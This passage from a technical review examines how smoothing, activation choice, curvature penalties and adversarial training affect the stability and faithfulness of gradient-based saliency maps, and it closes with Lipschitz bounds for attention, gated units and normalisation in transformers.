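Beta-smoothing has a similar problem. In the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, gradient maps at small β resembled those of other explanation methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. For one architecture, DenseNet-121, they had to start the attack at β = 30 because the softplus map at lower β did not resemble the ReLU map.

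One argument for smoothing the explanation is that a user may want to know how the network behaves over a neighbourhood rather than at one point. *SmoothGrad* argues that when the gradient fluctuates rapidly, its local average is more meaningful than its value at a single input. The paper also concedes that a noisy map may be a faithful description of what the network does.

By Stein's lemma, the average gradient that SmoothGrad estimates equals E[z f(x + z)]/σ², which is the formula for the slopes in a least-squares regression of the network's output on the noise. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the linear model that best fits the original network over the noisy neighbourhood. For F around (0.51, 0.49) with σ = 0.1, this model has a typical error of 0.042, compared with 0.089 for the linear approximation from the exact gradient. The exact gradient does worse because it ignores the kink.

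A SmoothGrad map therefore accurately describes the network's average slope over a neighbourhood of the input, but it misleads a reader who takes it for the slope at the input itself. Because σ sets the size of that neighbourhood, it is part of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report theirs, including which neighbourhood counts as local. The Gaussian neighbourhood may also be the wrong choice, since it consists of noisy images that the network may never receive in use. In a deep network, beta-smoothing cannot be interpreted as describing a neighbourhood, because replacing each unit separately does not correspond to averaging over any set of inputs.

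### Stability across training runs

Another kind of stability is whether two networks trained for the same task produce the same explanation. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 image classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. They also compared networks with different training procedures and architectures. To smooth the maps, they used 100 noisy copies of each image, with a σ of 15% of the pixel range.

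The table gives two measures from their tests. Structural similarity compares the overall appearance of two maps, and overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Networks compared | Map | Structural similarity, plain and smoothed | Overlap, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training images | Gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
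| ResNet50, different training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270, 0.326 | 0.085, 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different training procedures | Gradient | 0.150, 0.179 | 0.050, 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.102, 0.167 | 0.035, 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268, 0.242 | 0.053, 0.121 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap, but from a very low level. After smoothing, the gradient maps of the two ResNet50 networks trained on different images shared about 109 of their top 500 pixels (an overlap of 0.122), compared with 57 before. In the last row, structural similarity fell even though the overlap rose.

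Ye and Farnia also found that the distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily as σ increased. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because averaging gradients that point in different directions makes the map smaller, and smaller maps are closer together even if their patterns do not match. The overlap depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so shrinking the map does not affect it. The distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps of the same network rose with σ.

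Their theory supports the direction of the effect, but the effect may be small. The bound on instability contains the factor (1/σ)^(1/(1 + bc)), where b is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient with respect to the weights and c sets the size of the training steps. If bc is 9, doubling σ reduces the bound by only 7%. The theorem also assumes that b is finite, which ordinary ReLU training does not guarantee. Ye and Farnia cover that case by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights during training, which is another use of Gaussian blurring.

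Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to the purpose. An engineer investigating why a particular network misclassified an image needs a faithful map, even if another network would give a different one. A researcher using a network to discover which part of a retinal photograph indicates anaemia needs a result that does not depend on one training run. They note that a map that is stable across training runs may still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

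### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Another approach keeps the network's own gradients but limits their influence on the explanation. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the same straight path as Integrated Gradients. At each step, they divide the change in the output among the inputs using the weights

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

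where g_i is the partial derivative for input i. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions add up to the total change in the output. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a small τ concentrates them on the inputs with the largest gradients. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3.

Their stability theorem assumes that the network has Lipschitz constant L and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant M. For a path of length P and a small change of length d in the input, the attributions change by at most about

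(L + MP/2)d + (L²MP/(2τ))d

The first term limits the effect of changes in the network's response along the path, and the second limits the effect of changes in the weights. Only the second depends on τ. For F_β with β = 10 and a path from (0, 0) to (0.51, 0.49), L is 1, M is 5 and P is 0.71. The two coefficients are 2.77 and 0.59 at τ = 3, and the second rises to 17.7 at τ = 0.1.

ReLU networks do not satisfy the assumption about M, so Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to the blurred network f_σ, whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant of order L/σ. They point out that f_σ can be arbitrarily close to the original network, but the guarantee weakens as σ shrinks and disappears in the limit. It therefore does not cover the ReLU network whose gradients the method uses.

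In the running example, with baseline (0, 0) and τ = 3, the attributions for F are (0.297, 0.213) at (0.51, 0.49) and (0.213, 0.297) at (0.49, 0.51). They differ by 0.12, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. The jump is smaller, but it does not vanish as the inputs move closer together.

The method also gives credit to inputs that have no effect. At (0.9, 0.1), F equals x1 along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.9, 0). The new method gives (0.524, 0.376), because an input with zero gradient still receives a positive weight. An even split would give 0.45 to each input. Evening out the weights makes an explanation stable, but removes information about which inputs matter.

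Myana and colleagues applied 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest change in the attributions. They report an average improvement of about 55 times over the next-best method. Two of their three measures use the absolute size of the change, so a method that produces small attributions automatically scores well. The third, relative input stability, corrects for this by dividing the relative change in the attributions by the relative change in the input. The table gives the improvement over the next-best method on each network.

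| Network | Activations | Improvement in largest absolute change | Improvement in relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 116 times | 11.7 times |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth parts | 51 times | 4.5 times |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 60 times | 5.0 times |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 31 times | 1.4 times |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 79 times | 7.3 times |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 200 times | 12.7 times |

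The average improvement on the relative measure is about sevenfold. In another test, on pet photographs, the method had the worst relative stability of the six methods on one network, ViT-B.

The same experiments included SmoothGrad in a test of how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are revealed in order of attribution. SmoothGrad had the lowest score on all six networks, for example 0.18 on ResNet101 compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. This is consistent with the surrogate objection but does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the comparison did not include the plain gradient.

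Myana and colleagues conclude that the stability gains were as large on ReLU networks as on smooth ones. The table supports this on both measures, although only ResNet101 uses ReLU throughout. The theorem does not explain the result, since its guarantee covers only a blurred version of the ReLU networks. A likelier explanation is that the method evens out the weights the same way regardless of activation function.

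## Training networks with smoother activations

A smoothed explanation of a ReLU network doesn't exactly match the network. Training a smoother network avoids this mismatch, because its plain gradient is exact and changes gradually. In the running example, the softplus gradient at (0.51, 0.49) correctly explains F_β but not F. However, the smoother network may be less accurate or slower to train.

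### Three ways to reduce curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that a network's Hessian has an upper bound that depends on its weight norms and its activation's curvature, then tested whether reducing these quantities makes saliency maps more stable. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with five strengths of weight decay, using either ReLU (5 networks) or softplus at four values of β (20 networks). They trained another 120 softplus networks with a direct penalty on the Hessian.

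The penalty adds ζ‖H‖_F² to the training loss for each image, where ζ sets its strength. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random vector v with independent standard normal entries and using the identity

‖H‖_F² = E[‖Hv‖²]

The identity holds because v_i v_j averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, which leaves only the squared entries of H. One backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating the gradient's dot product with v gives Hv. For F_β with β = 10 at a point where x1 = x2, the four entries of H are 2.5 or −2.5, and their squares sum to 25. A single draw of v gives an estimate of 12.5(v1 − v2)², which also averages 25. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate from one draw was off by about 6%.

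This penalty needs a smooth activation, since the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured stability by adding random noise to all 10,000 test images and calculating the Pearson correlation between the maps before and after. The correlation is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. It ignores their overall scale, so small gradients do not improve the score. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. For a 32×32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, this is a step of length 1.4, five times the barely visible step of 0.28.

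The table compares a ReLU network without weight decay to one that combines moderate weight decay, softplus with β = 10 and a Hessian penalty.

| Explanation method | ReLU network | Combined measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

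Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

### How much softplus contributes

The rise from 0.32 to 0.73 is not mainly an effect of the activation function. Adding the measures one at a time gives:

| Network | Correlation of gradient maps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 85.75% |
| ReLU with weight decay | 0.45 | 88.63% |
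| Softplus with β = 10 and weight decay | 0.49 | 88.84% |
| The same with the Hessian penalty | 0.73 | 88.24% |

Replacing ReLU with softplus adds only 0.04, while the penalty adds 0.24. Softplus with the penalty also reaches 0.73 without weight decay. At β = 10, softplus helps mainly by making the penalty possible.

A smaller β has a larger effect of its own. These networks use neither weight decay nor the penalty:

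| Activation | Average Hessian norm | Correlation, 0.5% noise | Correlation, 2.5% noise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Not measured | 0.73 | 0.32 | 85.75% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 504 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 85.61% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 281 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 85.60% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 59 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 85.60% |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 39 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 84.51% |

Softplus with β = 1 nearly doubles the correlation at the higher noise level and barely changes accuracy. With β = 10, it helps noticeably only at the lower noise level, probably because its slope rises over such a narrow range that larger noise pushes many units' inputs all the way across it, much as it pushes a ReLU unit's input across the kink.

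Smoother activations reduce accuracy more when networks are trained with weight decay, which the most accurate networks need. At the moderate strength used above, accuracy falls from 88.63% with ReLU to 86.80% with β = 1 and 85.36% with β = 0.5. With weight decay ten times as strong, it falls from 86.10% with ReLU to 77.60% with β = 0.5. Small differences may be due to chance, because there is only one network for each setting. One of the 145 networks reached just 64%, although networks with almost identical settings reached about 80%.

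The test used random noise, so it does not show how well the networks resist someone who deliberately searches for a misleading map. When Dombrowski and colleagues instead turned a few random pixels black or white, softplus and the Hessian penalty still helped, but less.

### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how grainy a map looks instead of how much it changes under noise. They first replace each pixel's score with its rank, so the overall size of the gradient has no effect. A Fourier transform then splits the map into waves, which range from broad light and dark areas to differences between neighbouring pixels. Their measure, expected frequency, is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their power, so it is higher for grainier maps.

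Mehrpanah and colleagues also define an explanation gap, which measures how far an explanation departs from the network. It is the squared distance between the network's gradient and the gradient of the surrogate that an explanation method explains, summed over the data. Most methods do not state their surrogate, so the researchers estimate the gap from the difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

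They trained convolutional networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table multiplies all values by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: estimated gap | Softplus, β = 0.9: expected frequency | Softplus, β = 0.9: estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
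| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the network's later layers and enlarges it to the size of the image.

The softplus network's plain gradient is smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, which averages gradients over noisy inputs. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network as well smooths the gradient only a little more. The plain gradient also describes the network in use, so no surrogate is needed.

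However, the estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. A mirror image of a saliency map has the same expected frequency as the original, so its estimated gap is zero even though it highlights the wrong side of the picture. An explanation has to assign importance to the right pixels, so the measure's insensitivity to shifts and rotations is a drawback here, although Mehrpanah and colleagues present it as an advantage. The small gap of 0.007 for Integrated Gradients shows only that its maps are about as grainy as the plain gradient's, not that they highlight the same pixels.

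### Slower training and lower accuracy

The softplus networks trained more slowly, so to compare networks of similar accuracy, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette once validation accuracy reached 60%. This is low for the dataset, on which an ordinary ResNet-18 trained by Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3%. The large difference in graininess was therefore measured on weak classifiers, and it could be smaller or larger in fully trained ones.

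When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 passes through the data, networks with a smaller β had lower validation accuracy. They attribute this to smoother networks being less able to learn fine detail. They also note that standard methods for choosing starting weights work better with ReLU, so a training procedure designed for softplus might recover some of the lost accuracy. Maps were still grainier with a larger β, though the trend was less clear.

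The main result, that average expected frequency rises with β, held for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette, each tested with ten sets of starting weights. Individual networks varied around this trend.

Batch normalisation also affected the maps, making them much grainier. Residual connections made them slightly grainier, and depth had little effect. In untrained networks, by contrast, Balduzzi and colleagues found that residual connections kept the gradients at nearby inputs more alike. Both findings can be true, because graininess is about neighbouring pixels in a single map, while Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients across neighbouring inputs.

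### ReLU and GELU in vision transformers

Vision transformers usually use GELU. To separate the effect of GELU from that of the architecture, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ViT-B16 on Imagenette with ReLU and with GELU. The plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU.

Their theory predicts the opposite order, with ReLU giving the grainier map. The difference of 0.009 is small enough to come from the starting weights, so it is not good evidence that GELU makes maps grainier. But both values are far below the 0.390 of the convolutional ReLU network, so the architecture probably mattered more than the activation. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that their theory, based on simpler networks, may not describe transformers well.

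GELU also differs from softplus in that it is not convex. *Playing the network backward* (2026) treats each ReLU unit as a choice between passing a signal on and stopping it. With softplus, the choice is random, and the slope is the probability of passing the signal on. GELU does not fit this description because its slope goes below 0 and above 1, so it cannot be a probability. Results for softplus therefore do not automatically carry over to GELU, even though both are smooth.

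### Penalising curvature in a ReLU network

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, keep ReLU and penalise the Hessian of the training loss instead of the Hessian of a class score. The loss has a non-zero Hessian because it includes the softmax, the smooth function that turns class scores into probabilities. Their penalty is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. For two classes with scores z1 and z2, this is

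p(1 − p)‖∇z1 − ∇z2‖²

where p is the predicted probability of the first class.

This formula does not measure the kinks. The penalty falls if the scores become less steep or the prediction becomes more confident, but neither change removes a jump in the gradient's direction. For the same two gradients, the penalty is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5.

The penalty still worked in practice. Wang and colleagues attacked the explanations of 500 CIFAR-10 images with small changes meant to alter the map but not the predicted class. The penalised network was more stable than an ordinary one on nearly every measure and about as stable as one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. Their main measure compares only the directions of the original and altered maps, so smaller gradients alone cannot explain the improvement. A third method, IG-NORM, which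 penalises changes in Integrated Gradients during training, gave the most stable maps, but it took much longer and reduced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the Lipschitz constant of a saliency map is at most of the same order as that of the network. The earlier example of sin(kx)/k shows that this is false. A separate result about the Hessian justifies their penalty better, but it applies only to twice-differentiable functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

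Wang and colleagues describe a more direct training method, which pushes the borders between linear regions away from the training examples so that the gradient stays constant over a larger area around each one. They note that provable methods of this kind do not yet scale to large models.

### Low-curvature networks

A penalty on the Hessian can favour networks with small gradients. Multiplying F_β by 0.01 divides its Hessian by 100, but the pattern of its saliency map changes just as quickly with the input. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the spectral norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. This normalised curvature stays the same when the function is rescaled. For F_β with β = 10, it is 5/0.707, or about 7.1, at a point where x1 = x2.

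To reduce it without computing a Hessian, they use a bound built from the individual layers. In one dimension, the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = Σ_i (f_i″/f_i′) × (the product of the slopes of all layers before layer i)

A network therefore has low curvature if each activation has low curvature and the earlier layers are not steep. The published formula mistakenly also multiplies each term by layer i's own slope. For a single softplus unit with β = 10, evaluated at zero, it gives 2.5 instead of the correct 5. The error does not undermine the training method, because the method's penalty is a simpler sum that does not use the exact bound.

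The bound suggests using softplus with a very small β, but ordinary softplus then produces large outputs. Its value at zero is ln(2)/β, and a chain of n units starting from zero gives ln(n + 1)/β. With ten units and β = 0.1, the output is 24. Srinivas and colleagues subtract the value at zero:

centred softplus(x) = ln((1 + exp(βx))/2)/β

This function equals zero at x = 0 for every β. It approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β shrinks, so a layer can become almost linear without its output growing. Subtracting a constant does not change the activation's slope or curvature.

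During training, the network learns a separate β for each activation layer, and the penalty discourages large values. Spectral normalisation keeps the weight matrices at norm 1. Batch normalisation needs its own limit because it can also make a layer steeper. A strict limit of 1 often stopped the network from training, so Srinivas and colleagues let each layer learn its limit and penalised the limit's logarithm.

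This penalty requires only an ordinary backward pass, while penalising the Hessian requires extra ones. Srinivas and colleagues report much lower curvature and more stable gradients than in standard networks, with similar accuracy and a fraction of the computation used by adversarial training.

### Explanations from 1-Lipschitz networks

Clean saliency maps do not require low curvature. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) train networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 using a loss from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. In the standard form for two classes, the loss is lowest for the 1-Lipschitz function whose average differs most between the classes.

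"On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks: An Optimal Transport Perspective" reports saliency maps that have little noise, concentrate on the essential parts of the image, and agree unusually well with the parts people consider important. It also proves that the gradient points along the transport plan, which pairs images of one class with images of the other, and towards the nearest change that would alter the prediction. The gradient therefore shows how to change the image to get a different prediction.

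The gradient has this meaning because of the loss, not just the Lipschitz constant. The method also doesn't guarantee that the gradient changes gradually. Suppose that every example of one class is at 0, and the examples of the other are split equally between −1 and 1. The best 1-Lipschitz function between −1 and 1 is −|x|, up to an added constant. Its gradient correctly points towards the first class on both sides of 0, but it jumps from 1 to −1 at 0, where the examples of that class are.

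### Adversarial training and two kinds of stability

Adversarial training finds the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) argues that this may make gradients less sensitive to the input and more faithful to the network.

The March 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues finds a less consistent benefit. They compare ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The block applies a Gaussian filter after the first convolutional or residual block, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps. It smooths differences between neighbouring positions, not the activation function.

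They measure stability in two ways. Input stability is the similarity between the map of an image and the map of the same image with noise added. For output instability, they divide the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and take the largest value over nearby images with the same predicted class. Sparsity is close to 1 when a few pixels receive almost all the importance. Faithfulness measures how much performance drops as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. The table shows their results for the plain gradient.

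| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
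| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training improved input stability, and Gaussian blurring improved it further. Adversarial training also increased output instability on all three datasets. Gaussian blurring reversed part of that increase, but the ordinary network still had the lowest output instability on each dataset. Other filters sometimes did better. On Imagenette, for example, a simple averaging filter reduced output instability to 2.52, below the ordinary network's 2.74.

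Part of this trade-off may come from the measure itself. Output instability divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training makes the scores change less. If training halves the change in the scores and reduces the change in the map by a third, output instability rises by a third, even though the map has become more stable.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy much more than softplus alone did, by about 10 percentage points on the two smaller datasets and by 25 on Imagenette. But it made the networks much more resistant to altered images, raising accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 4.8% to 54.3%.

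### Is a cleaner map a better explanation?

A clean-looking map is not always more informative than a noisy one. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised sparsity from 0.54 to 0.74 but lowered faithfulness from 0.22 to 0.21. With Integrated Gradients, adding the blurring block raised sparsity from 0.77 to 0.82 compared with ordinary training, but lowered faithfulness from 0.32 to 0.28. Both improved in other cases, so a sparser map is not reliably more or less faithful. Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between networks, because networks differ in how strongly missing pixels affect them.

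A stable explanation method is not necessarily informative, since a method that returned the same picture for every image would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, guided backpropagation on the ordinary ReLU network scored 0.78, higher than the 0.73 of the plain gradient on the network with all three smoothing measures. But Wang and colleagues excluded guided backpropagation from their study because it may not be sensitive to the model it is meant to explain.

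The exact gradient of a smooth network can still mislead if it is taken of the wrong quantity. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the gradients of class scores can be independent of the model's behaviour. Suppose a network's two class scores are x1 and 0. Adding 10x2 to both scores leaves every predicted probability the same, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. But the gradient of the first score changes from (1, 0) to (1, 10), so a saliency map now ranks x2 first, although x2 has no effect on the prediction. Both versions are linear, so curvature is not the cause. Differentiating the difference between the two scores avoids the problem.

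People may also trust a clean map more than they should. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
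| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 |

In a direct comparison, 58% of the students chose the map from the network with blurring as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network. The students gave the ordinary networks the lowest trust ratings, even though these were about 10 percentage points more accurate on both datasets. The study included no task in which students predicted what a network would do or spotted its mistakes, which would have tested whether the maps helped them understand it.

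### What is missing for tanh

Dombrowski and colleagues test ReLU and softplus, and Mehrpanah and colleagues test those two and GELU. Their results support using a smoother activation than ReLU in some networks. None of these studies compares tanh with ReLU or softplus, so they do not show that tanh gives better explanations.

The curvature bound gives a rough prediction for tanh, whose largest second derivative is 0.770, the same as that of softplus with β = 3.1. If only curvature mattered, the correlation between gradient maps in the CIFAR-10 test with 2.5% noise would fall between the 0.39 measured at β = 5 and the 0.61 measured at β = 1. But tanh flattens on both sides, and training with it could lead to different weights. Saturated units could also hide important inputs while keeping the map stable, so a fair test would have to measure faithfulness as well as stability.

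## Smoothness in transformer models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, rarely use ReLU. They usually use GELU or SiLU, which have no kinks where the gradient could jump. But transformers also multiply signals that depend on the input, and the slope of these products can be arbitrarily large. Even with smooth activations, gradients don't reliably predict what happens when a researcher replaces an internal signal, because a replacement is a large change.

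A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) as a vector. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Words cannot change gradually, so researchers take the input gradient of a language model with respect to the token vectors.

### Which activations current models use

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU. Later open-weight models mostly use gated units, which multiply an activation's output by a second signal. Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 use SwiGLU, a gated unit based on SiLU, while Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use GeGLU, which is based on GELU.

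Some transformers still use a form of ReLU. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use squared ReLU, as does the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Squared ReLU has no kink, so its gradient does not jump.

A model with smooth activations can still have jumps. Many large open-weight models, including Kimi K2, use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router scores many feedforward blocks for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. A tiny change in the input can change the ranking, so that one block replaces another. If both have a weight of 0.2 when they switch, the layer's output jumps by 0.2 times the difference between their outputs. As with JumpReLU, the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

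### Why attention has no global bound

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. For each token, a softmax turns its scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

The softmax has a small Lipschitz constant, which Luo and colleagues calculate as exactly 1/2, correcting an earlier value of 1. But attention multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this product is not Lipschitz when the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

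Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and every weight matrix is 1. The output for the first token is then

f_1 = Σ_j p_j x_j, with p_j proportional to exp(x_1 x_j)

Let the three tokens be 0, s and −s. The first token's scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. Raising x_1 slightly shifts weight from −s to s. The shift is faster when s is large, and each unit of shifted weight also changes the output more. The derivative of the output with respect to x_1 is

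(1 + 2s²)/3

The derivative is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every input. In general, the derivative contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not bound the derivative.

"The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" proposes L2 attention, which bases each score on the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. L2 attention is Lipschitz for inputs of any size if the queries and keys share weights. For N tokens, the bound on its Lipschitz constant grows roughly like √N log N.

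### Gated units

A gated unit has the same difficulty. In SwiGLU, each unit computes

SiLU(w · x) × (v · x)

where w and v are weight vectors. With one input and both weights equal to 1, this is x times SiLU(x), which is close to x² for large x. Its slope is about 20 at x = 10 and 200 at x = 100, although SiLU's own slope never exceeds about 1.1.

In this example, the second derivative stays below 2.33, so the gradient is Lipschitz. The gradient is not Lipschitz when the two signals vary separately. For SiLU(a) × b, the second derivative with respect to a is b/2 at a = 0, which grows without limit as b increases. A gated layer can therefore have unbounded slope and curvature even though its weights are finite and its activation is smooth.

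### What normalisation layers change

Normalisation layers keep the signals that enter attention and feedforward layers from growing without limit. RMSNorm, a common type, computes

norm(x) = γ ⊙ √d x/‖x‖

where d is the number of entries in the token's vector and γ holds a learned factor for each entry. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the size of the output depends only on the learned parameters, however large x is.

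Normalisation is very steep near zero. With two entries and γ = 1, RMSNorm sends (0.001, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (−0.001, 0) to (−1.41, 0), so inputs 0.002 apart produce outputs 2.83 apart.

To avoid dividing by zero, software usually adds a small constant ε to the mean squared entry before taking the square root. The largest slope is then 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. If ε is 0, the slope has no upper limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official code for *LipsFormer*, an earlier vision transformer designed to be Lipschitz, may have no finite Lipschitz bound for this reason.

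A transformer that normalises the input to every attention and feedforward layer, with a positive ε, has a finite Lipschitz constant for a fixed number of tokens, provided it has no jumps. The normalisation is Lipschitz, and so is the next layer over the bounded range of inputs it can receive. This is consistent with the theorem by Kim and colleagues, which concerns the attention layer on its own.

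The resulting bound is far too large to be useful. Even if each attention or feedforward layer had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the normalisation and residual connection would multiply the bound by 317 at each layer, giving about 10⁶⁰ over 24 layers. The actual slope is usually much smaller, because typical token vectors are far from zero.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives another reason not to worry about the lack of a global Lipschitz bound. There are finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded. This argument, too, guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant but not a small one.

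### How steep attention is on realistic inputs

If every token vector has length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of attention on n tokens is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. With both norms equal to 1 and 100 tokens, the bound is 39 for R = 1 and about 3,470 for R = 10. It grows like √n, whereas another bound in the survey by Luo and colleagues grows like n².

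Castin and colleagues also measured the steepness of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. Steepness grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a passage 16 times as long made attention about twice as steep. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew like √n, so the same increase in length would make attention four times as steep. In the trained GPT-2, however, steepness on ordinary text could grow faster than √n, probably because the size of its tokens after normalisation varied with passage length.

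These measurements are for single attention layers. Myana and colleagues write that, for a whole deep network, the Lipschitz constants of the output and its gradient are generally intractable.

### Training transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues set out to train language models with a Lipschitz bound chosen in advance. They removed the normalisation layers and limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They also made three changes to the architecture:

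- GELU divided by 1.1289, its largest slope, replaced squared ReLU.
- Residual connections took a weighted average of a layer's input and output instead of their sum.
- Attention divided the scores by the length of the query vector instead of by its square root.

They tested models with 145 million parameters on the NanoGPT speedrun. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

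| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speedrun model | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy took four times as much training data and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. This model's small activations suggest that it operates far from the worst case, so its true constant may be much lower.

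The trade-off was milder on a smaller problem. A model with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a standard model, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the standard model may not have been carefully tuned.

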